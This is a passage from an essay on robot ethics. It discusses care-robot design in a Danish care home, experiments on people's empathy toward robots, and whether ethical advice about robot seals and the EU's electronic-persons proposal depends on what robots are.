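- **Complexity:** The team describes each interaction from at least three points of view, those of the person, her partner and society.
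- **Context:** The same act can mean different things in different places, so the team keeps getting feedback from the place where people will use the robot.
- **Values first:** Robots "may only do what humans should but cannot do".

A rescue robot that enters a collapsing building easily passes the last test, because people ought to save the victims but can't do so safely. A team in Denmark found that a care robot passes it less easily.

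### Three jobs in a Danish care home

The team belonged to SMOOTH, a project to build one robot that would do three jobs in a care home in the municipality of Køge. Its engineers had not used ISR from the start, so Fischer and colleagues tried a "light" version. At a conference in Vienna in 2018, they presented the three jobs to outside experts in psychiatry, philosophy, sociology and design. The experts discussed the plans with the developers, then answered questions in writing about each of the five principles.

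By then, ordinary user-centred design, not ISR, had changed the plans a good deal. A researcher had watched the home for 24 hours, and the team had interviewed residents and staff and run workshops with them. The robot was originally meant to bring people water, because many old people lose their sense of thirst. But none of the residents drank water, and two carers looked after five or six of them during the day and knew what each liked to drink and from which cup. The team changed the robot's task to serving coffee, hoping that people would stay and talk in the common room between meals.

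| Job | Plan after user-centred design | What the ISR discussion added |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry and rubbish | The robot carries loads, and stays outside residents' rooms where privacy or hygiene requires it | A robot that carries rubbish and later brings coffee may offend residents' dignity |
| Drinks | The robot serves coffee and encourages people to sit together | The robot should face the people it serves, but the drinks are on its back |
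| Guiding | The robot accompanies residents to meals, indoors only | A resident may feel second-class if a robot fetches her and a person fetches her neighbour |

The position of the drinks shows how the process principle works. An early sketch had the tray in front, but the engineers moved it to the back because it would have blocked the robot's laser scanner, and a second scanner would cost about €5,000. This is a sensible saving to someone who thinks of the robot as an object, but someone who thinks about the interaction will notice that the robot turns its back on each guest before serving her, which would be odd behavior in a waiter.

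Applying the complexity principle, the group asked whom the robot was for. Residents would be the main users in two of its three jobs, but the team had started from tasks that took up the carers' time. The experts also noticed that carers took every opportunity to touch residents in a friendly way, even when just walking with them or passing by, which the robot couldn't do. The group suggested that it might sing or show pictures of grandchildren instead, though a song seems unlikely to replace friendly touch.

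Sometimes the discussion only made a conflict clearer. The psychiatrist recommended a robot that looked like a person or an animal, because people with severe dementia are more likely to recognise such a shape. The carers, relatives and two residents in a focus group had wanted one that didn't look human, and ISR had no rule for deciding between the two preferences.

The biggest conflict was over money. The team had calculated that staff in a home with about 50 residents spend 19.2 hours a day moving laundry and rubbish, 8.13 serving water and 4.2 guiding people. It estimated that if three leased robots took over these tasks with the help of one extra carer, the home would save more than a million kroner a year, or about €135,000. The savings depend on a single design being able to do all three jobs. About a quarter of the hours come from serving water, which the residents in Køge didn't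 drink. Serving each resident a drink she liked would be harder for a robot.

A robot that saves money by doing carers' work seems to break the rule that robots may do only what people cannot. Fischer and colleagues suggest that "cannot" could also cover a lack of carers. In a survey, 73 per cent of Danish municipalities had reported a shortage of qualified staff for elder care, and if a government also refused to admit carers from abroad, there might be nobody to do the work. But a government could then make almost any replacement acceptable by creating the shortage itself. Fischer and colleagues say that the wording is deliberately vague so that people will argue about what it should mean. This may work in a seminar, but a company that has already spent its budget on a robot will be tempted to choose the most convenient meaning.

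In the end, the engineers accepted that they had responsibilities nobody had trained them for, and that other experts could help. The group came to doubt whether one robot should do all three jobs. But the jobs stayed the same, the final design still had the drinks on the back, and nobody resolved the conflict between cost and care.

The trial is weak evidence for ISR. The experts who answered the questions also co-wrote the article, and Seibt had devised the method. Nobody measured whether residents were better off. A psychiatrist, a philosopher and a designer might well have noticed the same problems if someone had just shown them the plans. Fischer and colleagues reply that ISR can have its full effect only when such experts work on a project continuously, and a team of 15 to 26 people was trying this elsewhere. That may be true, but a full-scale team is expensive, and the light version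 gives a care home little reason to pay for one.

### Is the scheme too elaborate?

Seibt's scheme quickly becomes very large. Each part of an act can be real or simulated in one of five ways, which makes six possibilities, so a partner whose side of the interaction has n parts can perform it in 6ⁿ ways. For a greeting with three parts, that is 216. People can simulate too, as a tired receptionist does when she smiles. If both partners have three parts, there are 216 × 216 = 46,656 combinations, which is more than any care-home manager will look through, and that is before including the seven perspectives.

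Seibt doesn't expect everyone to use the scheme with the same precision, just as a cook can say "salt" where a chemist might use a systematic name. The scheme's main purpose is to let researchers from different fields compare their results. Two trials may disagree about whether a greeting robot cheers people up, for example, because one robot recognised people and the other only smiled at the door.

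This is a good defence of the scheme as a research tool, but there is less evidence that the scheme is useful as a guide to practice. None of the findings in Køge depended on the five kinds of simulation, and the experts made their points about dignity, fairness and touch in ordinary words.

Simpler distinctions can also be enough to improve a recommendation. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) separates the human-likeness designers give a robot from the human-likeness users perceive in it. If residents overestimate a robot because it has eyelashes and sighs, the remedy is to change the design, but if they overestimate a plain box on wheels, it may be better to explain what it does. A policymaker who calls both problems "anthropomorphism" may choose the wrong remedy.

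### Can anyone describe an interaction without judging it?

The scheme also requires someone to decide what the parts of an act are. A good robot may come close to a real greeting if the parts are recognising someone, smiling and speaking, but it falls well short if goodwill is also a part. Watching more greetings cannot settle whether goodwill is essential, because people who disagree about that disagree about what a greeting is for. The same is true of care, and the parts chosen will largely determine whether a robot can provide it. Gunkel would expect this, because he puts ethics before ontology.

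Fischer and colleagues call Seibt's vocabulary "neutral", and they seem to mean mainly that it isn't specific to one discipline, so a psychologist and an engineer can both use it. They don't claim that the descriptions are free of values, and the complexity principle makes society's norms part of what an interaction is. They also think that values exist only in the interactions that realise them, so a team has to discover what matters most by working on a particular case. This is why they refuse to turn ISR into a manual with a fixed ranking of privacy, dignity and cost.

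That answer is reasonable, and a description can be useful even if values helped to shape it. Two people who disagree about whether goodwill is part of a greeting can still agree that the robot in the doorway has no goodwill. Both can tell the resident's family this, and the family can decide how much it matters.

But if values are there from the start, description doesn't really come before judgement, even in Seibt's own method. ISR's "values first" principle is an ethical rule for designers, needed because nobody yet knows how social robots will affect people. A team that followed it in Køge would first have asked whether carers could walk residents to lunch themselves, and only then worked out how the robot should say good morning.

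## What people's reactions to robots show

Seibt, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh all rely on the claim that people respond to robots as social partners. There are experiments to support this, but it is often unclear what a sympathetic reaction means. Suppose a woman refuses to hit a robot dog with a hammer. She might have any of these reasons:

- She believes that the blow would wrong the dog.
- She acts as if it would, though she doesn't believe it. Someone who knows that a glass floor is safe may still hesitate to step on it.
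- She fears what cruelty does to the person who is cruel, whatever it does to the dog.

A woman who refuses to hit a robot dog with a hammer may think it can suffer, may only be acting as if it could, or may be worried about cruelty. A researcher could try to distinguish these explanations by convincing her that the dog feels nothing and then asking her again. If she had refused because she thought it could suffer, she would probably now pick up the hammer. If she was only acting as if it could, she would agree that it feels nothing but still hesitate. If she was worried about cruelty, she would still refuse and would talk about people, not the dog. Most experiments record either what people do or what they say, so they can't distinguish all three.

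### A robot in a closet

In 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, ninety children in Seattle met a humanoid robot called Robovie. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) describe the experiment in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*. Thirty of the children were 9, thirty were 12 and thirty were 15. Robovie told each child about coral, asked for a hug (94 per cent gave one) and played a guessing game. Then a second experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn and said it had to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair, that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared of the dark. The experimenter answered that it was "just a robot" and led it in by the arm.

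An interviewer then questioned the child for fifty minutes. The table gives the percentage of children who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Stopping Robovie's turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
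| Robovie should get paid for teaching all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| A person can't sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| It would not be all right for aliens to sell Robovie | 70 | 73 | 47 | 63 |
| It would not be all right for aliens to crush Robovie | 87 | 93 | 57 | 79 |

For comparison, 98 per cent objected to putting a person in the closet, and nobody objected to putting a broom there.

Kahn and colleagues also used a stricter test, because someone can call an act "not all right" for reasons unrelated to the victim. In earlier research on the robot dog AIBO, for example, children who said it was wrong to throw AIBO away may only have thought it wasteful. To pass the stricter test, a child had to object to putting Robovie in the closet, say it would be wrong even in a country where people did this all the time, and give a reason such as fairness to Robovie or Robovie's feelings. Only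 31 per cent passed, compared with 74 per cent when the victim was a person. Worries about the experimenter's character didn't count, so this is fairly good evidence that about a third of the children believed the experimenter had wronged Robovie.

The questions about aliens had a similar purpose. The interviewer asked the children to imagine that aliens had come to an Earth with robots but no people, so that only the aliens' feelings or habits were at stake. Most children still objected to what the aliens did. But the answers about selling Robovie are puzzling, because only 11 per cent objected when the seller was a person. If selling Robovie wrongs it, it shouldn't matter whether the seller is a person or an alien. Perhaps some children thought the aliens were taking something that didn't belong to them.

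The children may also have been playing along. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued that people treat robots much as they treat characters in a play. Kahn and colleagues think this unlikely, because the children mostly kept to their views throughout the session, even when the interviewer challenged them. They also cite an experiment in which Rachel Severson asked 7- and 10-year-olds whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Children who ascribed feelings to the dinosaur said they weren't pretending, though children did report pretending when asked the same question about a stuffed dog.

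Some children probably believed what they said. But Robovie had told them that it had feelings, and its protests came from people. An operator controlled the robot from a computer because it could not yet behave this way by itself. When the interviewer said that another child had suspected this, 81 per cent of the children disagreed. A second interview, after the children learned the truth, could have shown whether their objections to the closet depended on what they believed about Robovie.

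### A mallet and a robot called Frank

Adults are harder to persuade that a robot has feelings, but they may still be reluctant to hurt one. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 adults to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that looks and moves like an insect. Each person first watched the robot while it was either moving or still. The experimenter then fixed it to a board with a magnet and handed the person a mallet.

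Before this, some people read a story about the robot. In one version it was Frank, who was friendly, got distracted easily and liked the colour red. In the other it was "this object", which had been around the laboratory for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since.

| Condition | Average hesitation (seconds) |
|---|---|
| No story | 3.53 |
| Story about Frank | 5.44 |
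| Story about the object | 6.06 |
| Robot had been moving | 4.84 |
| Robot had been still | 5.13 |

The effect of the stories is statistically fragile. Both differences only just passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, and neither would have passed if Darling and colleagues had used the more common two-tailed tests instead of one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in one direction only. The clearest difference was for robots that hadn't moved, where people hesitated for 6.45 seconds with a story and 2.58 without, but the researchers made that comparison after seeing the data. Movement made no significant difference, although people often assume that it is what makes a robot seem alive. Some participants disliked insects, which may have distorted the results.

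People who scored high on "empathic concern", a questionnaire measure of compassion, hesitated for 6.39 seconds, and the others for 3.55. This suggests that sympathy was involved, and not just fear of breaking something valuable. In an interview with Lalji (2015), in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, Darling said that people with high empathy "responded hugely to the framing" when the robot had the name Frank and a backstory, which somewhat overstates the result. Among people who saw a still robot, the correlation between empathic concern and hesitation was 0.37 with a story and −0.12 without one, a moderate difference in a small group. People also hesitated at least as long over the nameless object with a history as they did over Frank.

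One participant reported feeling sympathy for Frank because they had both been at the laboratory for a few months. Someone could feel the same sympathy for a cartoon character, so it doesn't show that the participant believed hitting Frank with the mallet would wrong him. Darling and colleagues mention an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to virtual characters and responded as if the victims were real. The mallet experiment similarly shows that some adults act as if a toy could be hurt, but their hesitation alone doesn't show what they believe. It doesn't rule out worries about cruelty either, since a compassionate person may also dislike being someone who smashes things on request.

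### Imagining a robot as a victim

People can describe wrongs done to a robot without believing that they are really wrongs. In late 2020, 442 adults in the United States watched a video of a robot that introduced itself as Ray. Some saw a humanlike Ray, some saw a spiderlike one with six legs, and some saw a machine with one eye and no legs. They then wrote short stories in which a human treated Ray well or badly in a particular way, such as by being caring, unfair or disloyal.

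In the stories, people who treated Ray well often included it in human society, for example by asking how it was or standing up for it when someone pushed in front of it in a queue. People who treated it badly hit it, called it names such as "can opener", or told it that it wasn't real. Some wrongs applied only to machines, such as treating Ray in a way that violated its warranty, which one writer thought would be unfair.

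The stories show that people readily understand what it would mean to wrong a robot, but not how many believe it is possible, because the writers were following instructions to imagine it. The analysis also left out answers that rejected the premise altogether, which were the most likely to come from people who think robots can't be wronged.

Researchers can ask about such beliefs more directly with a questionnaire. Jaime Banks and Nicholas Bowman published a scale in 2023 for measuring how far people perceive robots as moral patients. A shared scale makes it easier to compare results across robots and groups of people. But a high score still needs interpreting, since someone who agrees that a robot can suffer abuse may mean only that people can damage it.

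### How the answers change with age

The fifteen-year-olds in Seattle were less inclined than the younger children to think that Robovie had feelings or that putting it in the closet was wrong. In the first experiment in Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom's *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025), 116 children aged 4 to 13 answered questions about stories in which a boy called Matt pushed Drew over or called him a mean name. Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. In the second, 156 adults answered the same questions online. The table gives average ratings from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

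| Rating | Children: boy | Children: robot | Children: bear | Adults: boy | Adults: robot | Adults: bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can remember, plan and so on | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Can feel fear, hunger and so on | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| The push or the insult hurt Drew | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Children thought Matt hurt the robot nearly as much as he hurt the boy, whereas adults thought he hurt it about as much as he hurt the bear. In three experiments with 415 children, older children tended to deny that robots have feelings and gave robots less moral standing.

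However, the children thought on average that Matt had hurt the bear "a little bit", and few children over five can seriously think that a toy bear feels insults. They may have treated the question as part of the story, in which a bear with a name can be upset. If so, some of the robot's high score may come from the story too.

The adults' answers about punishment are harder to explain. They thought Matt had barely hurt the robot, yet on the same 0-to-3 scale they wanted him punished only 0.37 points less than for attacking a boy. They clearly weren't punishing him for the robot's suffering. They may have thought that a boy who pushes robots over is turning into a bully, which would fit the worry about cruelty. But they wanted him punished 0.93 points less for attacking the bear than for attacking the boy, though they thought the bear was hurt about as much as the robot. Bullying a bear seems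 no better for Matt's character than bullying a robot. Perhaps they were thinking of the cost, since robots are expensive. Reinecke and colleagues collected ratings but didn't collect reasons, so their results distinguish the effect of believing in suffering from other influences without identifying those influences.

Other research finds that children's rules about how to treat robots don't closely follow their views about robot minds. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba and the small humanoid robot Nao. They statistically grouped the questions by how similarly the children answered them, and questions about whether it was all right to hit or yell at a machine fell into a different group from questions about whether it had experiences or a mind. Neuroscience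 News reported that the children thought Alexa had more humanlike thoughts and emotions than Roomba, but that nobody should yell at or harm either. Many had probably learned that people shouldn't hit or yell, and applied the rule to the vacuum cleaner without thinking about its feelings.

The change in people's views of robots as they grow up doesn't by itself show that adults are right and children mistaken. Children learn more about machines as they get older, but they may also come to care more about whether a being is human. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues note in *Becoming speciesist* that children prioritise humans over animals less than adults do, and nobody thinks that children are wrong to believe that animals can feel. Kahn and colleagues, whose study included no adults, add that adolescents might simply be the most sceptical age group.

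### What people expect of AI systems

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and a sample of 825 adults chosen to represent the US population in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one sees or hears things and feels pleasure or pain. The table gives the median estimates of the probability that AI systems have it by a given date.

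| | In 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% |
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% |

This appears to be the survey that Schwitzgebel cites. The median researcher gave a 25 per cent probability of conscious AI by 2034, which doesn't mean that 25 per cent of researchers expect it by then. Only 6.2 per cent of the researchers who received the invitation took part, but the invitation didn't reveal the topic, so an interest in machine consciousness can't have attracted them. AI has changed a great deal since then, and people's estimates may have changed too.

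The survey is weak evidence of how people react to robots. The forecasts were about "AI systems", which need not have a body, and many respondents may have pictured a chatbot. They weren't looking at a machine that turned its head or asked for a hug. Someone could put the probability that machines have feelings at 1 per cent and still hesitate to hit Frank with a mallet. But the survey suggests that most adults in 2024 did not believe that existing machines could feel, so such a belief is a less plausible explanation for adults' sympathy for robots.

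People who think that a machine can feel may still not think that they owe it much. Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. Even then, both groups were split over whether its welfare deserved protection for its own sake. Support for protecting such systems was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

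### From a reaction to moral standing

The adults in Reinecke and colleagues' study reasoned roughly as the properties view says people should. The more feelings they ascribed to Drew, the more they thought the attack had hurt him, while his memory and ability to plan made no clear difference. But eight of the ninety children in Seattle gave Robovie high moral standing and fairly little mind or friendship, and the respondents who supposed that an AI system could feel were still divided about protecting it. Even if people do care about feelings, that doesn't show that feelings are what matters morally, or that any robot has them.

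Adults also thought the robot had considerable ability to remember and plan, but almost no feelings. Floridi and Sanders could say that ordinary people already recognise agents without an inner life. But they can't infer from this that such robots are moral agents, because few people would blame a diary for containing the wrong appointment or a satnav for planning a bad route.

Someone who accepts ethical behaviourism has to be careful about drawing conclusions from the children's reactions to Robovie. The children heard it complain and inferred that it had feelings, but the complaints were scripted and a person controlled the robot. Danaher would fairly reply that fifteen minutes is too short a test. The children's reactions are then evidence about how quickly people draw conclusions from behaviour, and the robot's behaviour still has to be tested.

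These studies seem to support the relational view most, since they show people forming relations with robots and judging them accordingly. But the mallet experiment raises a problem for that view. All the Hexbugs were the same model, and people may have hesitated longer over some because they had read a few sentences about them. If reactions like this gave a robot moral standing, an experimenter could give it moral standing by writing a short description. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could reply that reading about a robot isn't a relation, and that they mean what develops when people live with one. That is a good answer, but then these short experiments hardly test their view. Testing it would require following families who have lived with a robot for years.

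The children also found Robovie hard to classify, which seems to support Gunkel's and Seibt's claim that robots don't fit our categories. When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 per cent of the children said yes, 48 per cent said no, and 38 per cent wouldn't choose. One child called it "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues speculate that people may be creating a new kind of being, much as mixing red and yellow makes orange. But people can be unsure how to classify something that already belongs to a familiar kind. Naturalists long took coral for a plant, though it is an animal. The children's uncertainty is a good reason for Seibt to look for better descriptions, but it doesn't show that Robovie was a new kind of thing.

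No study of people's reactions could show that a robot can be wronged. Odysseus wronged the slave girls he hanged, even if his neighbours saw nothing wrong with it. Similarly, a robot dog would not start to feel pain because everyone believed it did. Reactions can be evidence of a mind if they respond to something that reveals one, as an experienced vet's impression of a dog does. But vets can check their impressions against what they know about injuries and nerves. Nobody has a similar check on impressions of robots, and designers can create those impressions on purpose.

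Reactions do matter directly to people's own welfare. If putting a robot in a closet upsets a child, that is a reason not to do it in front of her, whether or not the robot minds. A further worry is that cruelty to robots makes people crueller to each other. To test this, researchers would have to assign people at random to treat robots roughly or gently and then observe how they treat other people. None of the studies described here did that. Kahn and colleagues take the worry seriously because of research on violent television and video games, which is only indirect evidence about robots.

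Kahn and colleagues see a dilemma for anyone who designs a robot to look after an eight-year-old boy. If the robot does whatever he says, he may get used to having a servant and miss the arguments through which children learn to take turns. If it objects and says that he has hurt its feelings, as Robovie did, he may learn to be fair, but from a machine that makes false claims about itself. They say they have no easy answer. A robot could perhaps insist on its turn by citing the rules of the game instead of its feelings, and it would be worth testing whether children learn as much from that.

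## Does an ethical recommendation need an account of what the robot is?

Studies of people's reactions can help a care home predict how residents will respond to a robot, but they can't tell the home what it ought to do. A recommendation also needs a moral claim. Suppose someone advises the nurses on a dementia ward not to leave a woman alone with a robot seal. The argument might go like this:

1. Nurses should not let a resident form a false belief just to save themselves time.
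2. If they leave this woman alone with the seal to save time, she will come to believe that it is a living animal.
3. So they should not leave her alone with it to save time.

Line 1 is the moral premise and line 2 is the descriptive one. Most people would accept something like line 1. Roboethicists disagree more about whether line 2 has to describe the robot's mind, the category it belongs to, or what happens between the robot and the woman.

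### What Hume's gap shows

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. A cook can't get from "this soup contains peanuts" to "I ought not to serve it" by logic alone. She also needs a moral premise, such as that she shouldn't harm her guests. But she still needs to read the label, because what that premise requires of her depends on the ingredients and her guests' allergies.

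Gunkel used Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" to separate whether robots can have rights from whether they should. The answer to the first question can still settle the second for someone who holds a moral premise connecting them. For example, if people ought not to cause pain without a good reason, it matters a great deal whether a robot can feel pain.

Facts about relations don't imply duties by themselves either. *该不该给AI发身份证？* (王, 2026), a Chinese article on whether AI should have an identity card, reports Gunkel's complaint that Darling infers how people ought to treat robots from how robots look to them. But "this woman treats the robot seal as her baby" is also a statement of fact, and no duty follows from it alone. Gunkel can add the premise he takes from Levinas, that we owe a response to whatever faces us. He then has to say whether a robot seal faces anyone, which requires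 describing what happens when somebody meets one.

### Which description each view needs

| View | What it has to describe | A claim about the seal that it might use |
|---|---|---|
| Applied ethics | What people do with the robot and what they need | Relatives visit less often once the ward has a seal |
| Robots as moral agents | How the robot controls what it does | The seal does not decide to comfort anyone |
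| Properties view | The robot's mind | The seal feels nothing when someone drops it |
| Coeckelbergh's relational view | How the robot appears to someone who lives with it | This woman knows the seal as her baby |
| Gunkel's relational view | The categories person and thing, and the robot's social presence | The seal is neither a person nor just a thing |
| Seibt's view | The interaction | The seal answers her voice without understanding her |

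Any advice about robots has to describe them in some way, but people who defend applied ethics usually claim only that they can do without a theory of robot minds. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, takes this position on the problems that come from using these machines, such as surveillance and manipulation. He says his discussion would apply equally well if AI and robotics were merely the latest form of automation. For instance, if a robot seal recorded what residents said, its manufacturer could invade their privacy whether or not the seal had a mind.

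Applied ethicists rely on claims about what robots are, but they don't have to defend every claim they rely on. A nurse can assume that a robot seal doesn't need food, for example, because nobody disputes it. An ethicist has to give an account of what the robot is only when people disagree about it and the advice depends on who is right. We can test whether the advice depends on it by changing the assumption about the robot and seeing whether the advice changes too.

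### A dementia ward decides about a robot seal

Suppose a charity offers a robot seal to a dementia ward. The Brisbane trial found that the seal did not clearly improve mood more than a plush toy did, so the manager might reasonably try a toy first and use the robot with residents who ignore it. She can decide this without a theory of robot minds, unless she has some reason to think the seal would suffer while stored away.

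If she accepts the seal, she has to answer harder questions. The table compares the answers for a seal that feels nothing with those for one that looks the same but can feel pleasure and pain.

| Question | If the seal feels nothing | If the seal has feelings |
|---|---|---|
| May nurses leave a resident to think that it is a living animal? | Only if the truth would harm her | The same |
| May they leave her to think that it likes her? | Only if the truth would harm her | Yes, if it does like her |
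| May it replace visits from people? | No | No |
| Whom does someone wrong by damaging it? | Its owner, and anyone who is attached to it | The seal as well |

A real seal eats, grows and dies, and the robot does none of these things even if it has feelings. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) includes "absence of life in the biological sense" among the characteristics of a smart robot. A resident who saves her fish for the robot is therefore mistaken on any theory of robot minds, and she eats less dinner as a result. The nurses should make sure she eats, but they don't have to correct her if the truth would only upset her.

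Gunkel might point out that "alive" can mean other things, as the Japanese word *inochi* does. A resident who calls the seal alive because it has a lively character may not be mistaken. The nurses can usually tell what she means by watching what she does with the fish.

Her belief that the seal likes her is different, because it is false if the seal has no feelings and might be true if it does. A nurse who says "He's pleased to see you" is telling a comforting untruth if the robot has no feelings. Hardly anyone doubts that the statement is untrue of the seals wards can buy today.

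The dispute about moral agency makes little difference here. If a robot seal learned which noises kept residents talking to it, Floridi and Sanders might call it the source of a resident's false belief. But they wouldn't blame it, and the nurses and the manufacturer would still be responsible for that belief.

### Pretence, simulation and deception

Whether anyone deceives the resident also depends on what she is doing when she comforts the seal. She may be pretending, as a child does with a doll. If so, she has no false belief to correct, and a nurse who asks how the baby slept is joining in a game.

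Seibt's account applies the "as if" to the robot instead. The woman really comforts the seal, and the seal simulates being comforted when it goes quiet. She may mistake the simulation for the real thing, and if the seal's design led her to do so, she is deceived in Sorell and Draper's sense. But she may also know that the seal is a machine and comfort it anyway, much as some people thank a voice assistant. In that case nobody is deceiving her, even though her affection is sincere and she may grieve when the seal breaks.

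The nurses should act differently in each case. If the woman is pretending, telling her that it's a robot would only spoil her game. If she knows what the seal is and loves it, they should warn her before they send it away for repair. If she believes that it feels comforted, they have to weigh telling her the truth against the distress it would cause her, and reconsider as her illness progresses.

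Critics weaken their case when they object both that companion robots deceive people and that people are only playing make-believe with them. Make-believe doesn't fool the person playing, so to show deception, critics have to show that the resident mistakes a simulation for the real thing. Matthias would still call a robot seal deceptive, because it appears to have feelings it doesn't have. But so does a glove puppet, and that would be an odd reason to ban puppets from the ward.

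Seibt's argument against make-believe was about treating a robot as a person. It is less convincing for a robot seal, since people can easily pretend to have a pet without committing themselves to anything. So the nurses have to judge whether a particular resident is pretending. Someone who is pretending can usually step out of the game, and might laugh if a nurse brought the seal a real herring. But a woman with dementia might lose track of the game halfway through, so the nurses can't settle the question permanently.

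### Visits and damage

A robot seal that had feelings would be something like a cat, and a woman with a cat still needs to see her daughter. A visitor brings news, notices a bruise, and remembers what the woman was like before she became ill. Seibt's approach is useful here because listing what happens during a visit shows how little of it the seal even simulates. The Sparrows' worry that managers will use robots to save on staff doesn't depend on whether the seal has a mind either. The European Parliament also said that robots should complement human abilities rather than replace them, and asked for special attention to emotional attachment among children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

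Coeckelbergh would want the ward to listen to the resident first, and the resident might not say what the manager expects. If her son shouts at her whenever he comes, she may be better off spending the afternoon with the seal, but that is because of how her son behaves, not what the seal is. If another resident has no visitors, the seal can't replace any visits, though the manager should ask herself whether she would have looked for a volunteer if the charity hadn't offered the seal.

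The answer about visits could change for a robot that understood the woman, remembered their conversations and cared what happened to her. The ward would then have to ask whether the robot really cared, which is a question about its mind. The ward's manager can ignore that question with the robot seal because it is so far from being such a machine.

Suppose a visiting teenager throws the seal at a wall. He wrongs the ward, which owns it, and the woman who thinks of it as her baby. On the properties view he probably doesn't wrong the seal, since even its behaviour, which Danaher would use as the test, falls far short of a mouse's. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would look at the seal's place in the woman's life, and on their view that might give the seal some claim on him.

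This disagreement matters in practice when the ward buys a replacement. If the boy wronged only the ward and the woman, he can put most of it right by apologising to her and paying for an identical seal, provided she accepts it. If he also wronged the seal, a new one doesn't make up for what he did, just as a new puppy doesn't make up for killing a dog.

### When nobody is sure whether the seal can be wronged

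The manager may think it very unlikely that the seal can be wronged without being certain. She can still decide whether to protect it by comparing what a rule would prevent with what it would cost. A protective rule is worth having if

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the robot can be wronged, H is the harm to the robot that the rule would prevent if it can be, and C is the rule's cost to people.

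H and C have to be in the same unit. Let one point be as bad as a resident losing ten minutes of a nurse's company. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

| Rule | H | C | The rule pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may throw the seal or pick it up by the tail | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Someone must keep the seal company whenever it is switched on | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

If p is 1 per cent, the rule about handling prevents an expected 0.01 × 500 = 5 points of harm at a loss of 2, so the ward should adopt it. The rule about company prevents an expected 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points at a loss of 400, which would leave the residents much worse off.

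The median AI researcher in Dreksler and colleagues' survey put the probability at 1 per cent for the AI systems of 2024. That seems too high for a robot seal, which is much simpler than the systems most respondents probably had in mind. At 0.1 per cent, the handling rule prevents only half a point of expected harm, which is no longer enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

But residents also benefit when people handle the seal gently, because some can't bear to see anyone hurt it. Including this benefit, B, changes the condition to p × H + B > C. If B is 3 points, the rule is worth adopting even if p is zero. The manager needs to estimate p only for a rule that burdens people more than it benefits them, and few wards would consider such a rule for a robot seal.

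The sum partly answers one of Gunkel's objections. According to 王, he thinks that people who wait for proof of consciousness before they give robots rights are in effect choosing to leave the question undecided. A manager who uses the sum acts on the probability she has now, without waiting for proof, and changes the rule if she learns more.

Nobody can measure p or H. Someone who imagines that the seal suffers horribly can make H so large that a one-in-a-million chance would justify almost any rule. So the break-even figures in the table are more useful than the products, because the manager doesn't need an exact value for p. She only has to judge whether it is above or below 40 per cent, which is easy for the rule about company.

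A relational theorist would reject the sum even if the numbers were perfect. In the sum, p is the probability of a fact about the seal that holds whether or not anyone interacts with it. On Coeckelbergh's view, the seal's standing depends on how particular people live with it, so there is no such fact whose probability the manager could estimate. He would probably add that she has already taken a moral stance by putting the seal in a calculation. Gunkel puts the response to another being before any judgement about what it is, so he would think she is wrong to start with what the seal is.

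Despite these objections, someone still has to decide whether soothing the seal is more important than spending time with a resident, because a nurse can't do both in the same ten minutes. Since Gunkel doesn't deny that there is a fact about what the robot is, it is hard to see why the manager shouldn't estimate how likely it is that the robot suffers.

### The proposal for electronic persons

Lawmakers have to put their assumptions in writing, which makes it easier to see which ones a proposal needs. The European Parliament adopted its resolution on robots by a wide margin on 16 February 2017, though its official records disagree about the exact vote. Its press release from that day (European Parliament, 2017) gives 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, as does Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017). The summary in the Parliament's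 *Civil law rules on robotics* gives 451, 138 and 20.

In the resolution, members asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register of robots. The last option listed was to create, "in the long run", a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution did not make any robot a person, and the Commission could decline to follow the recommendations as long as it gave reasons.

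Parliament did make some claims about what robots are. In the preamble to the resolution, members said that the more autonomous a robot is, the less people can regard it as a simple tool, and that this raises the question of whether robots fit the existing legal categories or need a new one. That question sounds a lot like Gunkel's. Both claims seem to have been controversial, since the Polish edition of the minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), lists separate recorded votes on them.

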